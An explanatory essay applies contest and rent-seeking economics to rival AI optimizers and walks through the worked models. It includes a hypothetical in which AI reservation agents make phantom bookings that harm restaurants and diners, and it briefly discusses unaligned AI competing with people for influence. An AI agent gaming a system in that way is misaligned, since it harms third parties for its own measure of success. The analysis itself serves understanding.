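# When Two Opposing AI Optimizers Cancel Out and the Side Effects Remain

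## Rivals whose efforts cancel, and who pays for them

In economics, a contest is a rivalry in which each side spends effort to raise its chance of winning a prize, and the loser does not get that effort back. Examples include advertising, lobbying, lawsuits and arms races. When the sides are evenly matched, their efforts can cancel out, leaving each side about where it would have been if neither had done anything. But the money has still been spent, and any effects on bystanders have still occurred. Firms, campaigns and individuals can now give this work to AI systems, which write the messages, place the bids and make the trades.

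The English economist Arthur Pigou analyzed this problem in advertising in *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920. He distinguished an investment's private net product, which is what the investor gets, from its social net product, which is what everyone together gets. Business people look only at the private return, so resources go to the wrong places wherever the two differ.

They come apart in what Pigou called competitive advertisement, whose only purpose is to move demand for a good from one seller to another. Sellers of salt, lumber or grain have little use for it, because buyers can easily test what they are getting. It flourishes where quality is hard to judge and goods come in small, distinctive packages. Pigou counted a good deal besides posters: travelling salesmen, lavish jewellers' windows, credit for customers, shops that stay open at hours their owners find costly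 and inconvenient. Up to a point all of this pays the firm that does it, and Pigou compared it to a nation's spending on armaments. (In a note on weapons he adds that improved armaments are no advantage to a country whose rivals have them too.)

Pigou saw three ways for such spending to end. In one, the rivals form an alliance and become a monopoly. He thought no general verdict was possible in that case, since a monopoly might produce either more or less than the rivals did.

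Or the spending may cancel. If two rivals try equally hard to draw the public away from each other, the result is the same as if neither had tried. Pigou illustrated this with a memorandum that a Mr. Butterworth gave to a government conference on railways in 1908. Butterworth complained that well-paid railway officers spent much of their time scheming to win traffic for their own line, "work in which the trading community has no interest", when they could have been finding ways to run the railway more cheaply. Pigou concluded that the social return on such spending is negative from the first pound onward.

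In the remaining case, one firm's goods replace the same quantity of equivalent goods from another. If both firms produce at the same cost, the public has no reason to care which one makes the sale, so the social return is zero. If one firm produces more cheaply, its advertising does some good and its rival's does harm. Pigou suspected, on what he admitted was "slight ground", that the less efficient firms advertise more, because they gain more from special packages that make quantities hard to compare. He therefore expected a net loss here too.

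Pigou puts the return on cancelling efforts below zero in the railway case, but at exactly zero when he imagines an efficient and an inefficient firm competing to a draw. He does not explain the difference. Most likely, the return is zero when the labour and capital used produce nothing, and below zero when the contest also pulls managers away from useful work.

Pigou made an exception for advertising that informs, since buyers might otherwise never hear of a new machine or a life insurance policy they need. Some advertising also creates a new taste, which lets producers work on a larger scale and sell more cheaply, although he granted that a Greek government campaign for currants probably took some sales from other foods. He cited estimates of £80 million a year for all advertising in the United Kingdom and £600 million for the world. He thought it plain that a considerable part of this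 was purely competitive, but he did not try to estimate the amount, so his argument explains how waste arises without measuring it.

### Why neither side stops

Why do both rivals keep spending if they would both be better off without it? Two terms help apply this question to AI systems. An optimizer is a system that searches for the actions that score highest on a measure it has been given. A deployer is the firm, campaign or person that uses an AI system for its own ends.

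Suppose two deployers, A and B, sell equivalent products, and their customers bring in a profit of 10 in all. Each deployer has an optimizer that can either hold back or escalate, which here means sending customers a flood of personalized messages. Escalating costs 2 and pulls 3 of profit away from the rival. (The numbers are invented; only their order matters.)

| | B holds back | B escalates |
|---|---|---|
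| **A holds back** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 2, B gets 6 |
| **A escalates** | A gets 6, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B holds back, A gets 6 by escalating and 5 by holding back. If B escalates, A gets 3 by escalating and 2 by holding back. Either way, A gets 1 more by escalating, and the same is true for B. So both escalate and get 3 each, although each would have gotten 5 if both had held back.

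This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side has a choice that is best for it whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if both make that choice than if neither does. The cell where both escalate is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices from which no side can gain by changing its own choice alone, though the result can still be bad for everyone. The cell where both hold back is not an equilibrium, since either side could move from 5 to 6 by escalating alone.

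Not every contest works this way. If escalating cost 4, each side would end up 1 worse off by escalating, whatever the other did, so both would hold back without any agreement. Rivals who meet repeatedly or can sign a binding agreement also face a different choice. Real contestants decide how much to spend as well as whether to, which is the subject of the economic theory of rent-seeking.

### What a contest costs, and to whom

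The 2 that each deployer pays is not the same thing as the cost to society. Three items need separating.

Some of a contestant's spending uses up resources, such as computing, electricity and the time of the staff who run the campaign. Other spending is a transfer, which moves money to someone else without consuming anything. Pigou makes this distinction in a note on newspaper advertising. He counts the labour and capital needed to produce the advertising as resources that go into it, but excludes any monopoly charge the newspaper adds. That charge makes the advertiser poorer and the newspaper richer by the same amount.

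Third-party costs and benefits fall on people outside the contest. In Pigou's account, they arise when one person, while serving a paying customer, incidentally helps or harms others who cannot be charged for the help or compensated for the harm. For example, rabbits from a landowner's game preserve overrun a neighbour's fields, or a lamp at a private door lights the street. Such effects can be large. Pigou reports a 1918 investigation that compared the weekly wash in smoky Manchester with that in clean Harrogate. It found that the smoke cost each working-class household in Manchester an extra 7½ pence a week in fuel and washing materials, or more than £290,000 a year for the whole city.

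In the example of A and B, we can assume that 1.5 of each deployer's 2 pays for resources and 0.5 is profit for the platform that carries the messages. We can also assume that each campaign takes up public time worth 1, spent reading and deleting messages. When both sides escalate, they lose 4 between them, while society loses 3 in resources and 2 in wasted time, a total of 5. The platform's profit of 1 isn't counted in that total because it is a transfer from the rivals.

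A little notation makes the general point. Let *a* be 1 if A escalates and 0 if it holds back, and let *b* be the same for B. Then

- A's profit = 5 + 3(*a* − *b*) − 2*a*
- society's loss = 2.5(*a* + *b*)

The rivals' relative position depends on the difference between their efforts, while the harm to society depends on the sum. When both escalate, their efforts cancel and neither gains an advantage, but the sum is as large as it can be, and so is the harm.

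The effect on third parties can also reverse the result. Suppose each campaign told customers something worth 3 to them. Two campaigns would then give the public information worth 6 against costs of 5, for a net gain of 1. This example puts numbers on Pigou's exception for informative advertising. A and B would still get 3 each and still wish they had both held back. So the rivals' regret is a poor guide to whether the public should want the contest to stop.

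It would also be a mistake to count the customers one rival loses to the other as a further cost. Pigou criticizes a similar error in canal owners' arguments against railways. When a better method lowers prices, buyers gain what the old producers lose, so counting only the producers' loss overstates the cost of progress. When a contest moves customers from one seller to an equally good one, the second seller's gain likewise offsets the first's loss, and only the cost of moving the customers remains to be counted.

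Harm to third parties needs particular attention with optimizers, because it isn't part of the score unless the deployer includes it. *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics*, a page on the wiki of the research group AI Impacts, gives an example about pesticides. A company could choose a less dangerous product, but it would cost more, so customers would go to a competitor that used the cheap one, and nobody would be better off. If every company had AI to search for more profitable pesticides, competition would favour chemicals that work better, but also chemicals whose harms are harder to trace to the maker.

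That is a thought experiment, and AI Impacts also offers counterarguments. AI might ease such situations as well as worsen them. For instance, better information about who is ahead could discourage an arms race, since a race requires some doubt about who will win.

### Trained alone, deployed among rivals

None of this requires AI, but the usual way of building AI systems makes it easy for a deployer to enter a contest without noticing. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, trace the problem through the stages of development. A language model first learns from a fixed body of text. Developers then adjust it against a frozen reward model, a program that scores its answers in place of a human judge, and measure it on fixed tests. The test questions don't change in response to the model's improvement, as rivals would. Once the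 system is in use, people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to it, and its performance departs from what the test results suggested. Trivedi and colleagues call this difference the train-test-deploy gap.

In the payoff table, A's profit rises from 5 to 6 when it tests its optimizer against a rival that holds back, so A concludes that the system is worth having. B runs the same test and gets the same result. Both then deploy, and each earns 3. Each has lost 2 instead of gaining 1, a difference of 3 from the test result.

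Security researchers have long faced this problem. *Metis AI* (2026) explains that standard classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) are designed on the assumption that the classifier doesn't affect the data it will see. When there are adversaries, performance falls quickly after deployment because they change what they send. Patching the classifier only shifts their effort elsewhere.

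Trivedi and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that optimization of this kind can be self-undermining. They split the effect of a small improvement in a system into two parts:

change in deployed performance = direct effect + effect through rivals' responses

The direct part is positive. The other part is negative if the rivals' adaptations hurt the deployer, and it outweighs the direct part if the rivals respond strongly enough. The system then does better on historical data but worse in use. The argument is sound given its assumptions, but it does not establish how often they hold. The payoff table shows a milder case, because B escalates whatever A does. A does worse than it expected because it tested against the wrong opponent, not because it provoked B's escalation.

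Even a perfect prediction of B's move would not change A's choice in the prisoner's dilemma, because A does better by escalating whether or not B does. Trivedi and colleagues may be right that a capable system could not fully predict its rivals, since the rivals would be modelling it in turn and any real calculation has to cut that regress short. But better prediction would not solve the problem here. Testing against realistic rivals would correct A's forecast without changing its incentive to escalate.

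In *Agent Island* (2026), a simulation inspired by the television show *Survivor*, AI agents have to persuade their opponents in order to stay in the game. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) set ten language models against one another in five classic games. The models had openly available weights and between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

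One of the games was Colonel Blotto, in which two sides each divide a force among several battlefields and try to win as many as possible. All ten models scored between 48.5 and 50.6 out of 100. The average has to be about 50, because what one side wins the other loses, but individual scores could have varied more. The largest model scored 50.4 and one of the smallest 50.6, so a deployer who paid for the larger model would have gained no advantage.

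Scores differed much more in other games. In Cournot duopoly, where two firms choose how much to produce, they ranged from 7.8 to 48.9. Mammadli and colleagues found that the Llama and Qwen models competed aggressively in this game while most of the others cooperated, and Llama and Qwen models earned the three highest scores. Aggressive play scored well in a field where many rivals held back, as one would expect from the payoff table. The models were small by the standards of late 2026, and they played single rounds of games that nobody had trained them for. The near-tie in Colonel Blotto may therefore not hold for stronger systems, or for systems built for one particular contest.

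Restaurant bookings may become an everyday example. Trivedi and colleagues imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027, when three competing AI reservation systems have learned to make phantom bookings to secure more tables for their own users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and prices rise with the apparent demand. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables and hundreds of people are unable to dine, although every system has done well by its own measure.

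The scenario is fictional, but the agents are already in use. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, describes them as a mass-market product that early users rely on to book restaurants and tennis courts. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) reports that British restaurants are struggling to manage automated reservation requests. Handling those requests burdens restaurants, which are not competing for the tables. Diners without an agent may also lose out. Barmann (2026), in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, asks whether a person booking by hand can still get a sought-after table.

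## How much of the prize a contest consumes

Economists have a standard way of working out how much rivals will spend on a contest. It grew out of an argument about tariffs.

### From import licences to a formula

By the early 1960s, economists had tried several times to measure what monopolies and tariffs cost society, and had always found the cost to be very small. In 1962, Robert Mundell warned that unless someone re-examined the theory behind these measurements, people would conclude that "economics has ceased to be important". Gordon Tullock quoted this warning at the start of his 1967 paper, *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*.

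The usual measure of the loss from a monopoly or tariff counted only the purchases people give up when the price rises. Tullock added what people spend to get the monopoly or tariff. If a monopoly is worth $1 million, would-be monopolists will spend money lobbying for it, and the lobbying produces nothing. Higgins, Shughart and Tollison explain in *Free entry and efficient rent seeking* that Tullock's early version had rivals spending exactly $1 for each $1 they hoped to capture. The whole monopoly profit then counts as a loss, on top of the lost purchases.

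Economists call a profit of this kind a rent, and competing for it rent-seeking. In *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), Anne Krueger studied governments that limited imports by issuing licences. Where officials handed out licences in proportion to a firm's capacity, a firm could get more of them by building plant that would stand idle. Where they divided licences among everyone who applied, too many small wholesalers entered the trade. When officials chose the recipients themselves, firms moved to the capital, hired the officials' relatives or paid bribes.

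A bribe looks like a mere transfer. But Krueger pointed out that bribes make government jobs worth more, so people spend years getting the credentials for those jobs, or stay unemployed while they try for one. The transfer becomes a prize in its own right, and the contest for it uses up resources. (The same could happen to the platform's profit in the example of A and B, if other platforms spent money trying to win it.)

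Krueger estimated that rents of all kinds came to 7.3% of India's national income in 1964, and that import licences alone were worth about 15% of Turkey's gross national product in 1968. Both figures measure the value of the prizes, not what people spent trying to win them. She thought it difficult, if not impossible, to observe how fiercely people compete for rents, and argued only that it would be surprising if nobody competed for prizes so large. The idea that rivals together spend as much as the prize is worth was therefore still an assumption. In 1980 Tullock published a model in which the share of the prize they spend could be calculated.

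### The Tullock contest

The model needs a contest success function, a formula that turns both sides' efforts into each side's chance of winning. If A puts in effort *x*₁ and B puts in *x*₂, A's chance in Tullock's version is

*p*₁ = *x*₁ʳ / (*x*₁ʳ + *x*₂ʳ)

and B has the remaining chance. If neither makes any effort, each wins half the time. The exponent *r* is the contest's decisiveness. Suppose A puts in twice as much effort as B. At *r* = 0 that makes no difference and A's chance is still one half. At *r* = 1 its chance is two thirds, at *r* = 2 it is four fifths, and at *r* = 10 it is 99.9%.

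*The theory of contests*, a 2007 survey by Corchón, opens with the case *r* = 1, in which two parties buy advertising and each one's chance of taking office equals its share of all the advertising. Corchón notes that *p*₁ can stand for a share of the prize, such as a share of customers, instead of a chance of winning all of it. Only the ratio of the efforts matters in this formula, so if both sides double their effort, the odds stay the same.

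Let the prize be worth *V* to each side and let each unit of effort cost *c*. A's expected profit is then *Vp*₁ − *cx*₁. One more unit of effort raises A's chance of winning by

*r* *x*₁ʳ⁻¹ *x*₂ʳ / (*x*₁ʳ + *x*₂ʳ)²

A should keep adding effort as long as this increase, multiplied by *V*, is more than *c*. It stops where the two are equal:

*V r* *x*₁ʳ⁻¹ *x*₂ʳ / (*x*₁ʳ + *x*₂ʳ)² = *c*

B faces the same calculation. In a symmetric contest, where costs, abilities and stakes are equal, both sides settle on the same effort *x*. Putting *x* in place of *x*₁ and *x*₂ makes the top of the fraction *x*²ʳ⁻¹ and the bottom 4*x*²ʳ, which leaves

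*rV* / (4*x*) = *c*, and so *x* = *rV* / (4*c*)

Each side spends *cx* = *rV*/4, so together they spend *rV*/2. Rent dissipation, the share of the prize that the contestants spend trying to win it, is therefore *r*/2. At *r* = 1, they use up half the prize.

Each side wins half the time, so its expected profit is *V*/2 − *rV*/4, which falls to zero at *r* = 2. Above 2, the formula gives both sides a loss. Either could do better by making no effort, so the formula no longer describes an equilibrium. Below 2, each side makes a profit, but as in the payoff table, it is smaller than if both had held back.

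With *n* equal rivals, the same steps give an effort of *r*(*n* − 1)*V*/(*n*²*c*) each and total spending of *rV*(*n* − 1)/*n*. This holds as long as no rival makes a loss, which requires *r* ≤ *n*/(*n* − 1). At *r* = 1 and *V* = 100, two rivals spend 50 in all, five spend 80 and ten spend 90. Each rival spends less as the field grows (25, then 16, then 9), but the total approaches the full prize. So at *r* = 1, the assumption that rivals spend $1 to capture $1 is nearly right for a crowded contest but gives twice the actual spending for two rivals.

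In Corchón's account, people enter a contest until it pays no better than their best alternative. At *r* = 1, each contestant's profit is *V*/*n*², where *V* is the prize and *n* is the number of contestants. With a prize of 100, five people enter if the alternative pays 4, and ten enter if it pays 1.

### Cheaper effort, same spending

The cost *c* doesn't appear in *rV*/4. Making effort cheaper changes how much effort each side buys, but not how much money it spends.

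Third parties, though, bear the effort and not the spending. Suppose each unit of effort does them harm *h*. The total harm is 2*hx*, or *hrV*/(2*c*). Here is what happens with *V* = 100, *r* = 1 and *h* = 0.5 when AI cuts the cost of effort by nine tenths:

| | *c* = 1 | *c* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort per side | 25 | 250 |
| Spending per side | 25 | 25 |
| Each side's chance of winning | 50% | 50% |
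| Expected profit per side | 25 | 25 |
| Total harm to third parties | 25 | 250 |

The harm to everyone else has grown tenfold, but the rivals' budgets and results are unchanged, so someone who looked only at those would conclude that the cheaper technology had made no difference. If all of the spending uses up real resources, the cost to society rises from 75 to 300, three times the value of the prize.

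Neither side keeps the saving. If both stayed at an effort of 25 after the price fell, each would pay only 2.5 and have an expected profit of 47.5. But A could then raise its effort to 133, which would lift its chance of winning to 84% and its profit to about 71. B's best reply to 133 is 232, and A's best reply to that is almost 250. The escalation stops at 250. Corchón points out that the best reply in this contest doesn't keep rising with the rival's effort. Here, if B went beyond 250, A would do best to cut back.

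Something similar may already be happening in scientific publishing and research funding. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) mentions a surge in funding proposals that observers have associated with AI, which might bring the cost of effort close to zero. At zero cost, the formula for *x* has no finite value, so something outside the model, such as a submission cap or the applicants' own time, would have to limit the number of proposals.

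The tenfold figure holds only if AI lowers the cost of the whole contest effort and changes nothing else. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) models authors who divide their work between research and presentation. If the two compete for the same resources, such as an author's time, making presentation easier draws effort away from research. If they don't compete, research effort stays the same. If the tool also reduces the competition between them, research effort can rise. Easier writing could therefore benefit or harm the public, depending on which case holds.

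#### Producing many attempts and keeping the best

An optimizer often works by generating many candidates and submitting the best one. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) analyzes competition between players who search this way. Each player pays *c* for a random draw, looks at it, and either stops or pays for another. Players can't see each other's draws. Whoever stops with the highest value wins the prize.

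In the symmetric equilibrium, all players use the same threshold and accept the first draw above it. Accepting a draw exactly at the threshold is worth nothing, because every rival ends up with a better one and the player certainly loses. A player at the threshold is indifferent between stopping and drawing again, so drawing again must also be worth nothing once its cost is subtracted. The cost of a draw, *c*, therefore equals the chance that it clears the threshold multiplied by *V*/*n*, the average value of an acceptable draw. This means that, on average, each player makes *V*/(*nc*) draws and all the players together spend exactly *V*.

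For two players and a prize of 100, that means each player makes 50 draws if a draw costs 1, and 500 if it costs 0.1. Either way, they spend 100 in total. As in the Tullock contest, the cost per draw doesn't change total spending, but here the players keep nothing.

The extra draws do improve the players' final entries. At a cost of 1, the players hold out for a draw in the top 2%, and at 0.1 they hold out for the top 0.2%. If the draws are prototypes and the public will use the winner, that improvement may be worth having. If they are advertisements for equivalent products, the improvement only makes both sides' advertisements more effective against each other.

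Ozdenoren and Erkurt find that limiting the number of attempts changes the result and lets players keep some of the prize. With one draw each, two players spend 2 in total when a draw costs 1 and 0.2 when it costs 0.1, so they keep what they save on cheaper draws.

#### When harm does not keep pace with effort

The tenfold rise in harm rests on the assumption that each unit of effort hurts third parties as much as the one before. That is reasonable for electricity or for requests that someone has to answer, but less so for messages, because people have only so much attention.

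Suppose people read at most 100 messages, picked at random, and ignore the rest. When the rivals send 500 in total, the harm is 50 instead of 250. The rivals still send 250 each, because each one's share of the messages sent determines its share of the messages read. But their messages now crowd out those of other senders. If schools and doctors send 50 messages, people read all of them when the rivals send 50 in total, but only about 9 when the rivals send 500.

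Alternatively, people might stop responding to messages of this kind. More effort would then no longer change the odds, which in effect means *r* would drop toward zero, and the rivals would have no reason to add more. Harm can also grow faster than effort, as when a restaurant that can handle 50 booking requests an hour receives 500 and stops answering the telephone.

### When the most effort always wins

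In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays its bid and the highest bidder wins the prize. A Tullock contest becomes an all-pay auction as *r* grows without limit.

No fixed level of spending is stable here. If both sides spend 40 on a prize of 100, either can win for certain by spending 41, and the same is true at 60 or 90. Near 100, a side does better to spend nothing. But its rival can then win by spending only 1, which the first side can outbid, so spending rises again.

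Equal rivals can make their spending unpredictable. Suppose B picks an amount from 0 to 100 at random, with every amount equally likely. If A spends 30, it wins 30% of the time, which is worth 30 on average, so it breaks even. If A spends 80, it wins 80% of the time and again breaks even. Every amount in that range works equally well for A, so A may as well choose at random in the same way, and then B has no reason to change either.

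Each side spends 50 on average, so together they spend the whole prize on average. In half of these contests, they spend more than the prize is worth. In the earlier example, the expected harm would be 50 at a cost of 1 and 500 at a cost of 0.1, both twice as much as at *r* = 1.

Contests needn't be perfectly decisive to have this effect. According to *From Monopoly to Competition* (Deng, Gafni and colleagues, 2021), *k* equal rivals dissipate the whole prize when *r* is at least *k*/(*k* − 1). This threshold is 2 for two rivals, 1.25 for five and about 1.11 for ten, and it approaches 1 as the number of rivals grows.

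Their main subject is who chooses the rules. Some organizers, such as an employer running a sales competition, want contestants to make as much effort as possible. Deng, Gafni and colleagues find that even when these organizers have to compete for entrants, it is an equilibrium for them to choose the contest that extracts the most effort. An organizer that earns money from effort may therefore have a reason to make the contest more decisive, even though the contestants would prefer a less decisive one.

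AI might change how decisive a contest is, as well as how much work it takes to compete. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) describes authors who polish their papers to get past reviewers. AI makes it easier for authors to polish papers and for reviewers to turn in something that looks like a review. Reviewers' effort determines how intense the contest between authors is, whereas the usual models, including the one above, treat *r* as fixed.

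### What leaves the rivals something

In practice, contestants often keep part of the prize, and the simplest reason is noise. When luck plays a large part in the result, effort has less effect on who wins and *r* is low. *Success functions in large contests* (Azrieli and Chambers, 2024) models a very large field in which a contestant's performance is effort plus a random amount, and everyone above a cut-off wins. A little more effort helps only if it lifts someone over the cut-off. When luck spreads performances widely, few contestants are close enough for a little more effort to do that, so most of them try less hard.

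Rivals may also differ in how much they want the prize. Suppose *r* = 1 and *c* = 1, and the prize is worth 100 to A but only 25 to B. Corchón's formulas have A spending 16 and B spending 4, and A wins 80% of the time. The total of 20 is well below the 50 that two rivals with stakes of 100 would spend. A's expected profit is 64, which is more than the 50 it would get from a free coin toss, so A would not want to give up the contest. B is left with 1. (The next section takes up unequal costs, including what happens when one side gets a cheaper technology before the other.)

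But efforts can still cancel when the contestants are unequal. Corchón also considers two contestants with equal costs and stakes when the odds favour one of them, A, from the start. If A would win 90% of the time with no effort on either side, each makes an effort of 0.9 × 0.1 × *V*/*c*. With a prize of 100 and a cost of 1, each spends 9. Together they spend 18, less than the 50 they would have spent with even odds, and A still wins 90% of the time.

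Rising marginal costs hold spending down too. Marginal costs rise when people get tired, or when a firm that needs more staff quickly has to pay overtime or hire less suitable workers. If an effort of *x* costs *x*ᵞ, with *γ* at 1 or more, then *n* equal rivals at *r* = 1 dissipate (1/*γ*)(*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize. Two rivals use up a quarter of the prize at *γ* = 2, compared with half at *γ* = 1.

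This limit on spending may weaken when software takes over the work. A deployer can often buy the thousandth message at about the price of the first, which corresponds to *γ* = 1. Replacing staff at *γ* = 2 with such a system would raise the rivals' combined spending on a prize of 100 from 25 to 50. So cheaper effort leaves spending unchanged when the price of every unit falls by the same proportion, but if AI mainly makes the later units cheaper, the rivals could spend more.

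Azrieli and Chambers show that the size of the prize can also affect the share of it that a contest dissipates. In Tullock's contest with a linear cost, the share is the same for large and small prizes. In their model, where the cost rises with the square of effort, doubling each prize doubles the share. They add that the share passes 100% when prizes are large enough, but that can't happen in equilibrium because anyone in their model can stay out for free. The formula must therefore stop applying before the share passes 100%.

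### Paying to prove quality

Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, reach a different conclusion about costs. In signalling, people spend money or effort on an action to show a quality that others can't see directly, and the same action takes less money or effort for people who have more of that quality. The standard example is a degree, which able students find easier to earn.

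Frankel and Kartik measure waste as the share of the benefit that a person uses up in proving that they deserve it. They look at an equilibrium in which people of different quality all choose different actions, so that observers can tell them apart. In the simplest case the waste is

*β* / (*β* + *σ*)

Here *β* is the percentage by which the reward rises when others think a person's quality is 1% higher, and *σ* is the percentage by which the cost of a given action falls when the person's quality really is 1% higher. In the textbook example both are 1, so half the benefit is wasted.

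This formula includes neither the difficulty of the action nor the size of the reward. If every grade in an exam becomes twice as hard to reach, candidates settle for lower grades but do as much work as before, because each still has to stand apart from those just below.

In a Tullock contest, by contrast, steeply rising costs do reduce the waste. The two models can still give the same result: when *n* candidates compete for one prize in Frankel and Kartik's model, with qualities spread evenly and *σ* = 1, the waste is (*n* − 1)/*n*, just as in a Tullock contest with *r* = 1 and linear costs. But at *γ* = 2, a Tullock contest never consumes more than half the prize, however many rivals join, while the signalling tournament approaches the whole of it. Luck limits the waste in Tullock's model, whereas in the signalling model the best candidate is certain to win, and in a crowded field there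 is always someone only slightly worse to outdo.

Unlike efforts that cancel out, signalling also lets observers learn who is better. Frankel and Kartik find that this information can justify the waste if people differ enough in quality and it helps employers invest in the right workers.

Their formula suggests that the share of the prize wasted depends on whom AI helps. If AI reduces the effort of writing application letters equally for everyone, people will write more elaborate letters and waste the same share as before. If it helps weak candidates more than strong ones, *σ* falls. At *β* = 1, the waste rises from 50% to 67% when *σ* falls from 1 to 0.5.

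### Contests with many rounds

Many contests take more than one round to decide. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of American presidential primaries and the long patent litigation between Apple and Samsung. Spending in such contests depends on the discouragement effect, in which the side that falls behind early sees less point in trying, and the leader can then ease off too.

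Suppose, for example, that a best-of-three contest has a prize of 100 and *r* = 1 in every round. If the score reaches 1–1, the last round is an ordinary Tullock contest, in which each side spends 25 and expects a profit of 25. At 1–0, the leader gets 100 if it wins the second round and expects 25 if it loses, so it has 75 at stake. The trailing side expects 25 if it wins and gets nothing if it loses. The leader spends about 14 and its rival less than 5, and the leader wins the round three times out of four. In the opening round, each side spends about 16.

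Expected total spending is 64, compared with 50 for a single round. Discouragement therefore doesn't reduce spending in a longer contest below that of a short one, but it does keep the total from reaching the full prize. Deng, Fu and colleagues prove that spending in a best-of-*K* contest stays below a fixed share of the prize no matter how many rounds there are. The same is true of a tug-of-war, where a side wins by getting a set number of rounds ahead. As the lead grows, the weaker side nearly gives up, even when the finish is still far away.

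They trace this to the fact that the order of wins and losses doesn't matter in these contests. An early win counts as much as a late one, and the leader keeps the benefit of an early win to the end.

Suppose the prize goes to the first side to win *K* rounds in a row. A single loss wipes out the leader's streak, so the side that is behind always has a reason to keep trying. As *K* grows, total spending approaches the full value of the prize, even though *r* is no higher than 1 in any round, a level at which two rivals in a single Tullock contest would spend at most half the prize. Noise in each round therefore does little to limit spending if leads don't last. Deng, Fu and colleagues show that, in general, a contest uses up nearly the whole prize if and only if whichever side is dominant will almost certainly lose that position before the end.

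Contests between optimizers could consume only part of the prize or nearly all of it. The rival may stop spending if customers stay with the firm that won them first, because an early lead then persists. But if every new model lets the trailing firm overtake the leader, the contest is closer to the one for consecutive wins, and both firms have reason to keep spending until almost none of the prize is left.

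## When the winner is arbitrary

When well-matched optimizers cancel each other out, people may call the winner arbitrary. They may mean that chance decided the result, that the odds were the same as if nobody had competed, or that the result had nothing to do with merit. Merit here means whatever the people choosing the winner would care about if they could see it, such as which product is better or which worker is more capable.

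A result is often arbitrary in one of these senses but not in others. In Corchón's example of an uneven contest, A wins 90% of the time whether or not the two sides compete. Competing doesn't change the odds, but luck plays only a small part. If A's head start comes from having the better product, then the better product usually wins. If a firm with a worse product wins because it rented a better language model, the odds did change and luck didn't decide the result, but merit had nothing to do with it.

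A coin toss would use far fewer resources than the contest, and it would work just as well if chance already decides the winner. But if the contest tends to pick the better product, a coin toss would pick that product less often.

### How much a small lead is worth

Evenly matched optimizers are likely to be separated by small leads, and decisiveness determines how much those leads count. In a Tullock contest, the side with slightly more effort wins this often:

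| Lead in effort | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 | *r* = 10 | *r* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.2% | 50.5% | 52.5% | 73.0% |
| 10% | 52.4% | 54.8% | 72.2% | over 99.9% |

At *r* = 1, a side that makes 10% more effort than its rival still loses 48 contests in 100. At *r* = 10, it loses only 28. Whether this is better depends on the source of the lead. A firm with a better product may keep its customers longer, value each of them more and so compete harder for them, in which case a high *r* favours merit. If the lead comes from a newer model or a faster connection, a high *r* favours the firm with that technical advantage.

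Even in a highly decisive contest, luck still determines which of two equal rivals wins. In an all-pay auction, the highest bid always wins, but equal rivals bid at random, so the luck comes from the bidding rather than the judging.

### Why both sides adopt

Suppose A and B compete for a prize of *V* = 100 at *r* = 1, and each unit of effort costs them 1. A then adopts an AI system that halves its cost. Both sides still do best to spend the same amount of money, so A gets twice as much effort as B and wins two times in three. With costs *c*₁ for A and *c*₂ for B, A's effort is *Vc*₂/(*c*₁ + *c*₂)², which here is 100/2.25, or about 44. Later B adopts the same system.

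| | Neither has AI | Only A has it | Both have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's effort | 25 | 44 | 50 |
| B's effort | 25 | 22 | 50 |
| Total effort | 50 | 67 | 100 |
| A's chance of winning | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| A's expected profit | 25 | 44 | 25 |
| B's expected profit | 25 | 11 | 25 |

A's gain has disappeared, and total effort has doubled. Both sides were still right to adopt, because adopting first takes a side from 25 to 44 and adopting second takes it from 11 to 25. B adopted because staying behind would have left it 14 worse off in every contest, not because it hoped to get ahead.

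If the system is free, the rivals end up no worse off than when they began. But each would pay up to about 13.9 for it, whatever the other did. If a seller charged 13, both would buy, and each would be left with 12 instead of 25. *Is AI Good for Democracy?*, an essay on the website of the security technologist Bruce Schneier, concludes that "the house always wins" in such a race, meaning that the companies selling AI gain whichever side pulls ahead.

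The result changes if the price rises to 15. A would still buy if B had not, since it would have 29 left after paying. B would then do better not to buy, because buying would leave it with 10 and not buying leaves it with 11. So a single buyer can keep a lasting advantage if the system is expensive, but neither side can if it is cheap.

Even with a cheap system, the early adopter keeps what it wins before its rival catches up. If the contest takes place every month and B needs three months to adopt, A gains 58 in that time and B loses 42. During those months, A wins two contests in three whether or not its product is better. A firm that is always first to the next system could stay ahead indefinitely.

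### Can a rival always match a strategy?

The adoption example assumes that B can get the same system and use it equally well. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) examines a much broader version of this idea. The name comes from a game theory argument, which shows that the second player in noughts and crosses can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too, because an extra move never hurts.

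Christiano imagines that unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that people don't share, controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. Jessica Taylor had argued that people could then expect to keep 99% of the influence over the long-run future. If they split into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the AI. This works only if every strategy open to the AI has a counterpart that a similarly sized group of people could use. The counterpart must also give them influence in a flexible form, such as money, because people don't yet know what they will want to do with it.

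If the assumption holds, competition leaves everyone's share of influence about where it started. But as Lukas Finnveden pointed out in a comment on the post, Taylor's argument works only in a zero-sum game, where whatever one side gains the other loses. In the real world, a side can also threaten to destroy things that everyone values.

Christiano calls the assumption a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may learn to build capable AI without learning to make it do what they want. Others directly concern persuasion.

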